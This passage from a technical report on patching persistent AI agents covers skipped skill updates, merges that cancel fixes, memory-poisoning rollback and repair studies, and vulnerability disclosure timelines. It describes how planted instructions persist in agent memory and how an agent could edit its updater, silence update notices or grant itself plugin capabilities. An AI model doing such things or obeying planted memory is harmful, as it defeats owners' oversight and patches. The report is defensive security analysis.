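Three copies with identical source edits can therefore run different code after installing the same release, if one owner updates from a terminal, another from a chat and the third from the desktop app. Nous Research says the desktop rule is meant to stop local edits from silently carrying over and breaking the updated program. The rule is also the best of the three for security, because the copy runs the maker's code and the owner can still get the edits back. An update from a chat restores the edits without anyone deciding that they are still safe, unless the owner has set the updater to discard them.

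An agent could also block its own updates by accident. Suppose its owner asks it to fix a small bug in Hermes, and it creates a branch (a separate line of development), edits a file and never finishes. The next update skips the code and prints a prominent warning with the commands that would fix the problem, but an owner who rarely looks at the machine may not read it.

Plugins, which are optional additions to the program, get less protection than source edits. If a plugin no longer works with the new release, the updater disables it, records the reason and continues the update, even though the owner deliberately installed the plugin.

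### The skipped skill

Hermes comes with a library of bundled skills for tasks such as sorting email and editing PDF files. The updater copies them into the owner's skills folder and records each one's hash in a list called a manifest. The change record in Nous Research's *Tools* (2026) dates this system, which protects "user modifications", to 19 February 2026. The same change gave agents a tool for creating, updating and deleting skills, so agents could also make modifications from the day the protection was introduced.

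At each update, the program compares the hash of the local skill, l, with the hash in the manifest, o:

- If l = o, it installs the maker's current version and records the new hash as o.
- If l ≠ o, it keeps the local version and leaves o as it was.

Suppose a bundled skill explains how to upload reports to online storage, but its upload command makes every report public. The skill's hash is h0. The agent learns that its owner wants file names to begin with the date and adds a line to the skill, which changes the hash to h1. The maker then discovers the flaw and issues a corrected skill. The updater skips the skill because h1 differs from h0. Hermes now shows the newest version number, but the agent still makes every report public.

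The line about dates was unrelated to the flaw. Waiting for another release doesn't help, because the manifest still contains h0 and the file still has the hash h1. According to the Nous Research documentation, an edited skill is "skipped forever".

The result depends on the order of events. If a copy receives the corrected skill before its agent adds the line about dates, it has both the fix and the preference. Two copies can therefore install the same releases and learn the same lesson, yet only one is safe. Traugott and Brown wanted to prevent this kind of outcome by fixing the order of changes. Even the safe copy will miss the next correction, because its skill now counts as edited.

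In the same situation, dpkg would have prompted the user, because both the local file and the maker's file had changed. Hermes checks only the local file. Like a convergence tool, it uses hashes to find what has drifted, but it leaves drifted skills alone instead of repairing them.

If an owner repairs the skill by hand, by pasting in the maker's corrected text, the flaw is removed but the updater will skip later fixes as well, because the file now has the hash h2 while the manifest still has h0. Hermes provides a reset command for this. By default, it keeps the current file and treats it as the new starting point, which leaves any flaw in it in place for the time being. With the "restore" option, it deletes the local version and installs the maker's. Owners who think to check can also list their modified skills and see the differences. Skills downloaded from public collections follow a similar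 rule, with an option to force the update.

Issue 20273 in the project's official GitHub repository, filed in May 2026, describes the same rule in the updater's code and shows how an agent could trigger it without any request from its owner. After an exchange with at least ten tool steps, a background process reviewed the conversation for lessons. Its prompt included the claim that "most sessions produce at least one skill update, even if small" and no instruction to leave bundled skills alone. If the agent edited one, the next update listed it as "user-modified (kept)", which sounds as if the owner had chosen the change. The updater could not distinguish an agent's accidental edit from an owner's deliberate one because both change the hash.

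The agent's general instructions at the time also told it to correct a skill at once if it found the skill outdated, incomplete or wrong. Skills with obvious faults were therefore more likely to contain local edits by the time the maker corrected them. A security flaw that never interferes with a task wouldn't prompt such edits, but the same file can contain another fault that would.

The issue's author wanted Hermes to stop the agent from editing bundled or downloaded skills. Owners could already protect individual skills by pinning them. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a separate cleanup process that manages only agent-created skills by default. However, Hermes still lets the agent itself edit bundled and downloaded skills by default. Deletions last too, because a bundled skill that is missing from the owner's folder stays missing until the owner restores it, according to Nous Research's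 *Bundled Skills Catalog*.

### Merges that undo a fix

Merging seems to keep both the fix and the local change. Git compares the two edited versions of a file with the version they both started from. If they changed different lines, Git accepts both sets of changes. If they changed the same lines in different ways, it reports a conflict. Hermes relies on merging when it restores source edits or updates an owner's own branch.

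The method compares only text, so it can produce a program in which one change cancels the other. Suppose a harness contains a function that downloads files from any address it finds in a message. An outsider could use it to reach devices on the owner's private network, so the maker adds a check to the function that refuses private addresses. Months earlier, the owner had asked the agent to speed up downloads from a file server at home, and the agent had edited another part of the program so that requests for private addresses bypass the function. Because the two changes are on different lines, Git merges them without a conflict. The merged program contains the maker's check, but requests for private addresses never reach it.

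Hermes's check of nine files would not catch this, because the merged program is valid. Someone would have to test whether the agent still downloads from private addresses.

Merging skills would probably be harder. A maker might add the sentence "Ask the owner before sending files outside the company" to a skill in which the agent has already written, further down, "The owner does not want questions about routine reports". The merge would keep both sentences, and the model would have to decide which one applies to a routine report going to an outsider. A maker could have a language model do the merging, since it might detect the contradiction, but the fix would then depend on that model's judgement, and it could be the same model that wrote the local sentence.

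### OpenClaw's treatment of local edits

OpenClaw's updater merges more cautiously when the owner has installed the program as a finished package. OpenClaw's *Update* lists an option for replaying local edits to the package's files. The updater replays trusted edits only if the new package has the same baseline, meaning the same original code for the edits to apply to. Otherwise it saves the edits so that the owner can recover them by hand. This avoids guessing how an old edit fits into changed code, but an edit in one file may still bypass a fix in another.

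For an installation that runs from source, the updater checks for uncommitted changes before it modifies anything, so it can stop while the edits are still intact. On the development channel, it rebases the owner's code on the newest official code, according to OpenClaw's *Release channels*. Rebasing reapplies the local commits on top of the new version, so an old edit can cancel a new fix, as in a merge.

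OpenClaw uses an edited skill in the workspace instead of the corrected one in the package, so the outcome for skills is much the same as in Hermes.

### Old updaters installing new ones

A maker can correct the updater, but the old updater has to install the correction. Traugott and Brown describe this bootstrapping problem with cfengine, a tool for administering many machines. To move to version 2, each machine had to fetch new instructions, install the new program, generate keys, fetch a configuration file in the new format and update its scheduled jobs. If the new configuration file arrived before the new program, the old program would fail on it. If the scheduled jobs changed too early, cfengine might not run at all. Traugott and Brown recommend tools that halt at the first error, because an old version that still works can repair the damage.

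OpenClaw's page on updates warns more than a dozen times that a new release can't repair the older updater that has to install it. For example, the updater in version 2026.9.4 stops when it finds a certain kind of damaged database record, which later updaters can repair before they begin. The owner therefore has to manually install the release that contains the repair and then run a repair command.

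Makers have some ways around this. OpenClaw's newer packages still include code that the 2026.10.1 updater looks for at the end of its run, so that the first upgrade from that version can finish normally. Hermes now runs only on Python 3.14, but its package still nominally accepts versions back to 3.11, only so that old installations can run the updater once more and let it install the newer Python.

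OpenClaw has also moved part of the decision about whether an update can go ahead into the new release. Its updater downloads the new package to a private folder and runs the package's own code, which checks the existing installation without changing it and either allows or blocks the update. A maker can then fix a faulty check in the same release that needs the fix. This works only if the old updater supports the handover, so it doesn't help the copies that are furthest behind.

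A security fix to the updater often protects only later updates, because the flawed updater still installs the update that contains the fix. There is a further risk if the agent has edited its updater's code, since the maker never tested the edited version with the new release.

### Who controls the updater?

Both products let the owner start an update through the agent. A Hermes owner can send the command "/update" from Telegram, Discord or Slack, and OpenClaw gives the agent a tool action called update.run that updates the installation it runs on. This probably gets patches installed sooner for people who use their assistant only through chat.

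It also means the updater usually runs under the same account as the agent. Unless the owner has restricted the agent's tools, an agent that can run commands under that account can also write to the updater's code and settings and, in Hermes, the manifest of hashes. The maker's fix then arrives only if the agent has left all of these working.

An agent can interfere with updates without trying to resist them. Hermes has a setting that turns off update notices in the command line, and a helpful agent might use it if its owner complains about the notices. A planted instruction could also lead the agent to turn them off. OpenClaw requires a separate option before an update may accept new capabilities in a plugin, even when the owner has told the updater to skip its other questions. This protects a person from agreeing too quickly, but an agent that can run commands can add the option itself.

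OpenClaw is introducing a stricter system for Linux servers called immutable releases. A separate account builds each new release in a restricted environment, without the agent's credentials or write access to its data or existing releases. The updater, running as root (the administrator's account), copies the result to a new folder and seals it. A pointer named "current" determines which sealed release runs. Before moving the pointer, the updater starts the new release on private copies of the agent's data. After moving it, the updater checks the running process. If the new release fails, the updater can return to the old one as long as the data is still compatible.

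In this arrangement, a chat message can't make the agent replace its own harness. The update.run action does not give the agent root privileges, and someone who has them must run the updater outside the agent's service. OpenClaw has not finished the rollout and does not yet have a setting or command for registering the build account.

Hermes's published Docker images achieve a similar separation more simply. A Docker image is a packaged file system from which a program runs in its own container. The updater inside the container does not install updates, even if someone has attached an editable copy of the source code. It only prints the command for fetching a new image from outside the container.

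Separate ownership brings the harness close to what Traugott and Brown call congruence, because every copy on a given release runs the same code and the agent has no ordinary way to alter it. It does much less to make learned state congruent. A new Hermes container uses the same data folder as the old one, so an edited skill with the hash h1 remains after the replacement. Separate ownership also requires an administrator. A company will have one, but someone running an assistant on a home computer may update less often once the agent can no longer do it for them.

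### Keeping edits or overwriting them

Owners' edits can be worth keeping, and so can what an agent learns by itself, such as the stored puzzle programs in Lenton and colleagues' experiments. Owners who lose such work in an update may put off the next one, which leaves later flaws unpatched. A local edit can also be a repair. Debian's manual warns package makers that a user may have changed a file "to fix the very problem" the new version addresses, so overwriting it carelessly could bring the problem back.

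These reasons are weaker when the owner doesn't know that an edit exists. In the reports example, nobody chose to keep the public upload command. The harms are also unequal, since an owner can remind an agent about dates in file names, but an agent that keeps the flaw will go on publishing reports. Traugott and Brown would rebuild any machine that no longer matches its description, because nobody can be sure what else has changed. That is too strict for an agent that is meant to learn, but it is reasonable for files that came from the maker and the owner never asked anyone to edit.

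An updater can also overwrite a file without destroying the edited version. When a Debian owner accepts the maker's file, dpkg keeps the old one beside it, and the Hermes desktop updater does much the same for source code. For security corrections to bundled skills, Hermes could install the maker's version, save the edited one and tell the owner, who could then ask the agent to add the line about dates again. For ordinary improvements, the present rule of keeping the edit seems fine. The maker would have to mark which corrections are urgent, since the manifest of hashes does not show this.

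Hermes could also record who made each edit. The agent normally changes skills through a dedicated tool, so the harness could mark these changes as the agent's, and the updater could protect the owner's edits more strongly than the agent's. Edits that the agent made with an ordinary shell command would not be marked and would still look like the owner's.

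## Should learned memory be kept, cleaned, rolled back or erased?

The updaters of Hermes and OpenClaw don't change an agent's memory. After a patch is installed, the owner still has to decide what to do with everything the copy wrote to memory while it had the flaw.

Erasing the memory removes every planted instruction, along with everything useful the agent has learned. Rolling back restores a snapshot, or saved copy, of the memory, and it only works if the snapshot is older than the compromise. Cleaning removes the bad entries and keeps the rest, so someone needs a way to tell them apart. Keeping the memory as it is takes no work and loses nothing, but it is only safe if there is evidence that nobody planted anything. For example, network logs might show that no outsider could reach the flawed service, or the flaw might not have allowed writing to memory.

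Without such evidence, an owner whose agent read hostile content should assume that some of it may have been stored. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes with four memory systems and three models. Planted content persisted in 84.2 per cent of cases, and in half of all cases it later caused the harm the researchers had defined. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems and found all of them susceptible.

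### A compromise on day 10 and a patch on day 30

Suppose a copy takes a snapshot of its memory every seven days, starting on day 0. An outsider plants an instruction on day 10, and the owner installs the patch on day 30. The snapshots from days 14, 21 and 28 may all contain the instruction, so the newest safe one is from day 7. Restoring it loses 23 days of learning, three from before the compromise and 20 from after it.

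If a copy takes a snapshot every s days, the compromise happens on day c and the owner restores the memory on day p, the loss in days is

p − s × ⌊c/s⌋

where ⌊c/s⌋ is c/s rounded down. Here that gives 30 − 7 × 1 = 23. (If a snapshot falls on the day of the compromise, the owner should use the one before it.) Daily snapshots would let the owner return to day 9 and lose 21 days, which is only two days better. Most of the loss comes from the 20 days between the compromise and the patch, so noticing the compromise sooner would help far more than taking snapshots more often.

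The owner often doesn't know when an agent was compromised. A planted fact "may be recalled and acted on weeks later", as a threat analyst explains in O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* If the agent first misbehaves on day 24, the owner may assume it was compromised that day and restore an earlier snapshot that already contains the planted fact. Without better evidence, the owner has to assume that the agent could have been compromised at any time since it began running the flawed release.

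| What the owner knows | Snapshot restored | Learning lost | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compromise happened on day 10 | Day 7 | 23 days | Gone |
| The agent first misbehaved on day 24, which the owner takes for the compromise | Day 21 | 9 days | Comes back |
| Only that the flawed release arrived on day 1 | Day 0 | 30 days | Gone |

Rolling back also requires a snapshot from before the compromise. If a copy of the agent keeps only its four latest weekly snapshots, it deletes the one from day 7 on day 35. If that was the last safe snapshot, an owner who discovers the problem on day 36 has nothing safe to restore. Planted instructions can outlast such an archive. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) describes one that persisted across sessions in an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets developers keep agent memory for up to 365 days.

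Restoring the memory doesn't remove the email or web page that the instruction came from. The restored agent has no record of reading it and may well read it again, so the owner should install the patch first and delete the hostile content if possible.

### Snapshots at every write

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a memory system that takes a snapshot after every change. It keeps an append-only log, in which each change goes at the end and nothing overwrites an earlier entry. If the log contains the events e1, e2, e3 and so on, version v of the memory is the state that the first t events produce:

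S(v) = snap(e1, …, et)

The system stores each of these states in full, which takes more storage but lets it restore one quickly without replaying the log.

The researchers also tried leaving the memory in place and telling the model to ignore everything after a certain point. On questions about long conversations, three small models scored below 3 per cent this way, compared with 31 to 39 per cent after a rollback. A line in the system prompt is therefore unlikely to be an adequate substitute for a rollback.

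ChronoMem users can also describe the version they want in words, but the system picked exactly the right one only 20.5 per cent of the time on the same conversations. An investigator with a date or version number can skip this search. Rolling back deletes the later versions, which may be the best evidence of what happened, so the investigator should copy them first.

Google's cloud service for agents can roll back a single memory to an earlier revision. This suits an owner who knows which entry is bad, but it leaves in place anything the agent has since derived from that entry.

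### Old data and new software

An owner who restores the memory from day 7 should keep the patched program from day 30, since the old program still contains the flaw. But the new program may need database tables or settings that did not exist on day 7. Makers usually supply a migration, a routine that converts old data to the new format. The restoration can fail if that routine is missing or cannot convert data from day 7.

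Hermes can have the same mismatch in the opposite direction, with old code and new data. One release changed how it stores sessions in its main database, and older releases can't safely use the upgraded database. According to Nous Research, the updater refuses to install an older release on an upgraded database and stops before changing any code. If someone moves the code back by hand, a running Hermes service shuts itself down within about 30 seconds. Reverting the code doesn't revert the data, so to go back, the owner has to stop the service, install the older release and restore a snapshot from before the update, which loses every later conversation.

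This procedure is for undoing a bad update, and it would not help in the day-10 example. Hermes takes its automatic snapshot just before an update, so the one from day 30 could contain 20 days of contamination. The standard snapshot also skips any file larger than 1 GiB, and if it fails, the update prints a warning and continues. An owner who wants to be able to recover learned state should schedule full backups separately.

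If an owner restores a bundled Hermes skill from day 7 but keeps the manifest of hashes from day 30, the updater will treat the old skill as a deliberate edit and won't update it. The owner should restore the skill and manifest together, then run the updater again. Old snapshots also contain old credentials, which the owner may have replaced after the attack.

### Recording where an entry came from

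Learned memory is much easier to clean if each entry has a provenance label, which records who or what the information came from. The maker can show these labels to the model as a warning or have the harness enforce them.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* (2026) describes a test that Shub Argha of the software company Arcade.dev ran on the warning approach. Telling an agent that stored context came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8 to 33.3 per cent. The foundation gives no details of the test and calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". It also recommends recording when an entry was written and which files existed at the time, so that the harness can detect outdated entries.

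*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared warnings with enforcement on six current models. Each model acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, run five times, and read documents containing 150 planted items in total, such as a false bank account for a supplier. Without any defence, 2 to 93 per cent of the items later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. With visible labels, the rate fell to 0 or 1 per cent for four models but was still 15 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

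In the enforced version, the harness blocked untrusted memories from starting actions such as payments unless the user confirmed them. No planted item succeeded on five of the models. On Llama, about 5 per cent succeeded, all because the simulated user approved a bad request. A user who approved half of such requests would have let 15 per cent through.

Enforcement also interrupts the user when nobody is attacking. The share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user fell from between 89 and 100 per cent to 86 per cent for every model. Each legitimate fact from outside required one question or confirmation, after which the harness treated it as the user's own statement. These interruptions seem acceptable for payments, though Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, and real users may not.

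Labels help most when an owner has to clean up. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Without labels, 67 to 93 per cent of the planted items that the agents had saved were still in memory, compared with none when entries were labelled. Motwani did not count how many good memories were removed with them. The harness labelled entries by session, so a genuine fact noted in the same session as a bad document would have been removed too.

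The harness has to record the source of a memory entry when the agent writes it. Louck (2026) points out in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that a summary in the agent's own words hides the source. Merging entries can also make users' own statements look untrusted. In Motwani's test without enforcement, the memory system combined users' statements with outside notes and marked the result as untrusted, so careful models asked users for details they had already given.

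Labels also have little effect if the harness uses them only to rank search results. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, lowered the ranking of memories from untrusted sources and found no statistically significant difference from having no defence. A low-ranked entry can still reach the model if it closely matches the request.

### Signatures, scanners and quarantine

A signed entry carries a code that the harness computes from the text and a secret key. If someone changes the text without the key, the code no longer matches. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a system called MemLineage that signs entries, records what each one was derived from and checks them whenever the agent retrieves them. The check would catch a script that overwrites memory files, as in Cisco's demonstration, as long as the script can't reach the key. But if the agent saved an instruction after reading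 a hostile email, the harness would sign that entry like any other, so the check would miss it.

Memory scanners look for suspicious content. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents in *MemPoison*. Without a defence, poisoned memory pushed between 55 and 67 per cent of answers towards the attacker's goal. A filter that looked for unusual entries reduced this to 43 per cent. Sanitising the memory text reduced it to 27 per cent overall, but only to 37 per cent at the highest difficulty level. In Motwani's tests, a simple keyword filter made no difference on any model. A scanner can therefore help an investigator choose which entries to examine first, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a memory is safe to keep.

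Many defences check memory entries only as the agent writes them, so they miss entries written before the patch. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) distinguishes these from defences that act when the agent reads a memory or is about to act on it. After a compromise, a maker needs at least one defence that works at these later stages, or a scanner that checks the whole store.

The owner can quarantine an entry that is suspicious but not clearly bad. The harness then keeps the entry for investigation but stops showing it to the model. This is safer than leaving the entry in use during a long review, and the owner can restore it if it turns out to be harmless.

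### Entries derived from a bad entry

Agents write summaries from conversations, profiles from summaries and skills from all of these, so a bad entry may have many descendants. If F is the set of entries known to be bad, a full cleanup has to cover

C(F) = Reach(F)

which means F and everything connected to it by a chain of "this was used to write that" links. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, built a system that first takes all of C(F) out of use. It then tries to rebuild the useful entries from sound sources, tests them and returns only those that pass. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, left 70 to 90 per cent of the affected entries available after someone deleted or corrected the source.

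MemoRepair left no affected entries in use when it had a complete record of links. When the researchers removed 1 per cent of the links, 17.7 per cent of affected entries stayed in use, and when they removed 5 per cent, 61.8 per cent did, because one missing link can hide a whole chain of descendants. Most agents already in use have no complete record, so their owners can't rely on this method to clean up old contamination.

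*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer links can be enough if the aim is only to correct a false fact. The researchers simulated a supply-chain assistant that received some wrong facts and later learned the right ones. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards, but leaving those in memory lowered accuracy on related questions from 99.6 to 90.7 per cent. To find them, the researchers had a language model record only the memories that supported each conclusion. For the longest chains of reasoning, this captured about half of the links, which were enough to find at least 95 per cent of the wrong conclusions. The same number of randomly selected links found only about two-thirds.

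These results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues dropped links without regard to their importance. Following every link still seems safer for a planted instruction. Chae and colleagues could check each conclusion against a known right answer, but such a check might miss an instruction's influence, since an instruction may affect a later entry without making it false.

Following every link can remove a great deal. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, count everything the model had in view when it wrote an entry as a source of that entry. If an entry has f source messages and the owner removes a random fraction p of all messages, the chance that the entry survives is about

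(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1 per cent chance of being removed, a memory entry written from 100 messages has a 37 per cent chance of surviving, and one written from four messages has a 96 per cent chance. In the researchers' main test, removing 1 per cent of messages erased 73.0 per cent of derived memories when the agent summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it worked through four messages at a time. The agent also gave better answers with the smaller windows. A maker can therefore make future cleanups erase much less memory by having the agent write each entry from fewer messages now.

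### How well repair works

*Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, found that only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has since provided some figures, comparing several kinds of repair on 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks that had gone wrong because of bad memories.

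| Repair | Failed answer corrected | Corrected answers that failed again | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 41% | 20% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34% | 43% | 79% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model judge what to repair | 77% | 12% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links and redo the affected steps | 85% | 27% | 100% | 5.7 |
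| Follow the links and redo most steps | 84% | 7% | 100% | 24.0 |

Erasing everything did badly on these tasks, presumably because many of the right answers depended on something in memory. Redoing most of the work gave the most lasting repair but needed about four times as many model calls as redoing only the affected steps. All of these tests used GPT-4o, an old model. The researchers identified the bad memories for each method, so the tests did not measure how well anyone could find them.

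Chen and colleagues tested this harder part by giving the agents a general request to repair their memory, without naming the planted content. The agents removed or neutralised that content and kept all the required harmless memories in 56.1 per cent of poisoned cases. The choice of memory system changed this rate by up to 41 percentage points. Asking an agent to clean its own memory is therefore unreliable, and the owner would not know whether it had worked.

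For the day-10 example, the best approach is probably to restore the memory from day 7 and quarantine everything from the next 23 days. The owner first puts back the facts they recognise as their own statements. The agent can ask about the others when it needs them, as in Motwani's enforced version. The owner then keeps much of the useful learning without having to prove that they have found every planted entry.

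### Changed weights

Some copies also learn by changing their weights, usually through an adapter trained on top of the model. Nobody can read through an adapter and delete the bad lines. If W is the original model and Δ is the change that training made, the copy runs W + Δ. When the maker releases a corrected model W′, the owner would like to run

W′ + Δ

Adding the maker's change to the tuned copy gives the same result as adding the learned change Δ to the patched model, since (W + Δ) + (W′ − W) = W′ + Δ. This works only if both models have the same structure. Even then, the merge may lose the fix, as merges of program code can, because Δ was learned for W and may push the model back towards the behaviour that the maker removed. The owner therefore has to test both the fix and the learned skill afterwards.

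If the bad behaviour is in Δ itself, a new base model may not remove it. The owner can then try unlearning, which means training a model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Zhao and colleagues tested this on an adapter for ToolLLaMA-7B, a small model that uses online tools. A 2025 method called LUNE, which trains the adapter on negative examples, produced repairs that passed validation 84.9 per cent of the time. Retraining without the bad examples passed 92.5 per cent of the time but needed 8.4 times as much computing.

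After a repair to only the weights, the agent still used outdated information in 83.4 per cent of its actions, because the information was also in its stored notes. Repairing only the notes left the weights almost unchanged. If an agent learns through both its weights and its notes, its owner has to repair both.

Unlearning may not last. Zhao and colleagues checked their adapters after the repair but not after another month of learning, and they caution that their method does not guarantee exact erasure. An agent that continues to train on its old records could learn the bad behaviour again, and even training on other material might bring back behaviour that unlearning had only suppressed. The owner should remove the bad examples from the training records and repeat the tests after each round of training.

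Replacing the weights is often simpler. An owner who still has the training records can clean them, discard the adapter and train a new one on the corrected model. This is better when the adapter is small, the new model has a different structure, or nobody knows which examples caused the problem. Without the records, discarding the adapter loses whatever it had learned, though any written notes and skills remain.

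### The owner's data

An agent's memory may contain a person's health information, habits and door codes, or a company's suppliers and bank details. Owners therefore have reasons beyond convenience to keep it, and sometimes equally strong reasons to delete parts of it permanently.

Ordinary deletion often leaves copies of a memory behind. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that deleting an original record left the copy in the agent's summary, while rewriting the summary, deleting it or blanking out the passage all removed it. Ameur and colleagues found that Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a separate history table. In their test, an attacker who obtained all the files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. The attacker recovered none from the researchers' own system, which encrypts each memory with a key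 that depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying one key makes a message and everything derived from it unreadable.

Snapshots make deletion harder. If the owner tells the agent on day 15 to forget a message from day 5, a snapshot from day 7 still contains it, and restoring that snapshot on day 30 brings the message back. The harness should keep a list of deletion requests, without the deleted text, and reapply it after every restoration. Encrypting the message and destroying the key when it is deleted can also solve this, as long as the snapshot does not include the key. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that some systems can't lawfully or safely keep complete records, which limits how far back their owners can investigate or roll back.

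A maker should not erase an agent's memory through an automatic update, even to remove a planted instruction. The maker usually can't see what the memory contains, and the company that owns the agent may need the entries to work out which payments the agent sent to the wrong account. An update that quarantines suspicious entries and lets the owner decide whether to delete them would stop most of the harm and preserve the evidence.

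## How should a flaw in an agent be reported and announced?

Owners can clean or roll back an agent's memory only if they know about a flaw and what an outsider could have changed through it. They usually find out through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes it once a fix is available or a deadline passes.

The maker confirms the report by reproducing the flaw, then writes and tests a fix. Until the fix is ready, the maker and the reporter keep the details secret under an embargo. The maker then releases the fix with an advisory, a notice that explains the flaw and what users should do about it. An organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers also publishes a CVE record, which security scanners use to find machines running an affected version.

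In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) give the dates for three flaws in Claude Code that their company, Check Point, reported to Anthropic. All three involved settings files that a stranger could place in a code repository.

| What the settings file could do | Reported | Fixed | Announced by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands without a clear warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August (36 days) | 29 August |
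| Start outside tools before the user agreed | 3 September 2025 | 22 September (19 days) | 3 October |
| Send the user's API key to an attacker | 28 October 2025 | 28 December (61 days) | 21 January 2026 |

Check Point published the full details on 25 February 2026, at least 59 days after each fix. These flaws were in code that every copy of a given version shared, so Anthropic could reproduce them on any machine and tell users which versions were safe. Both tasks are harder when a flaw depends on what an agent has learned.

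### Confirming a flaw that depends on learned state

According to OpenClaw's *Incident response*, the project's developers try to reproduce a reported flaw on supported releases and on the newest code. A flaw that depends on a particular note or an edited skill won't appear on a fresh installation, which has no memories and only the bundled skills, so the developers may reject a correct report.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* lists what owners should collect for a report: the version, the operating system, the session transcript, part of the log, what the attacker sent, what the agent did and whether the copy was open to the network. The list omits memory files, skills and the model's name.

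Owners may not want to send a stranger their agent's whole memory. A reporter can instead send only the entries that cause the flaw. To find them, the reporter makes a test copy of the agent, deletes half its memory entries and checks whether the flaw still occurs, then repeats this with whichever half produces it. If a single entry out of 1,000 causes the flaw, this takes about ten rounds. It takes longer if several entries cause it together, as they often do in drift. The reporter can then replace names and account numbers with invented ones, but has to test again, because the changes may remove whatever triggered the flaw.

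Models also don't always respond to the same input in the same way. If a flaw appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance that the maker sees it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a flaw appears in 5 per cent of runs, a maker who runs the agent ten times has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing it, and needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance. A useful report therefore includes the number of runs and the number of failures. It should also give the model and the date, since a provider may change a hosted model before the maker tries to reproduce the flaw.

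### Which copies are affected, and who has to act?

A CVE record normally identifies affected copies by a range of version numbers, but some flaws also depend on how the owner has set up the agent. *GHSA-7vwx-582j-j332*, an entry in GitLab's advisory database, says that a flaw affects only OpenClaw owners who have turned on the optional Microsoft Teams extension. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a flaw that is also limited to one feature and configuration. A maker could list conditions about learned state in the same way, for example that a fix doesn't reach copies whose agent has edited a certain bundled skill.

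A version range also misses copies that have installed the fix but may still hold planted entries, as in Ruflo's case. An advisory should address separately whether a copy is vulnerable now and whether it may have been altered earlier.

Several parties may have to act on one report. For example, an agent might read a hostile web page and save an instruction from it as a skill. The model's provider could train the model to resist such text, and the harness maker could require approval before the agent saves a skill, but only the owner can delete the skill already saved. If the faulty skill came from a public collection, its author has to correct it too. The harness maker is probably the best first contact, because it can run the same case with several models and, if the flaw appears with only one, forward the report to that model's provider.

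Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws and shared infrastructure for passing the reports to everyone who may be affected. They point out that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, often work on several providers' systems. They also want providers to run broad disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action. The proposals concern general-purpose AI, but a standard form could easily include a field for learned state.

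### OpenClaw's disclosures in 2026

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by mid-February. Another 150 followed by the end of February, while the developers were still merging earlier fixes, and the remaining 247 came in March and April. About half concerned either the gateway, which is OpenClaw's central control program, or its connections to chat services.

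The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in the browser page that owners use to control the agent. If a signed-in owner opened a malicious link, the page could send the owner's access token to an attacker, who could then change the agent's settings and run commands on the machine. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the release of the fixed version, 2026.1.29, to 30 January. The CVE record followed on 1 February, according to GCVE (2026), a European vulnerability database. On the same day, depthfirst, the security company that had reported the flaw, published a detailed account of the attack, *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). Owners had about two days to update before the method was public. Someone else had already found and reported the same bug, so it may not have been secret even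 during those two days.

An owner who wants to know how long a copy was at risk will find conflicting dates and versions. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 January, while the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) gives 3 February. The CVE record covers every version before 2026.1.29, but depthfirst lists versions only up to 2026.1.24-1. The cautious assumption is that a copy was at risk from the day its owner installed it until the day they updated it. For the earliest users, that period began in November 2025. The CVE record also lists the package under its former name, "clawdbot", so a scanner that searches only for "openclaw" could miss it.

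The second flaw, CVE-2026-33579, let a non-administrator who could pair new devices with the agent approve a device for administrator access. It scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity on one common scale. The official record, *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), lists 2026.3.28 as the fixed version and 29 March as the day the flaw became public. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, published the record on 31 March.

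For those two days, attackers could study the fix in OpenClaw's public source code, while organisations whose scanners rely on CVE records had no warning. Owners who updated automatically or followed the project's own advisories did not need the record. CISA listed no known exploitation on 1 April, so the delay may have done no harm. The delay was also fairly short for the project. Another OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-28475, became public on 15 February, but GCVE dates its record to 5 March, 18 days later.

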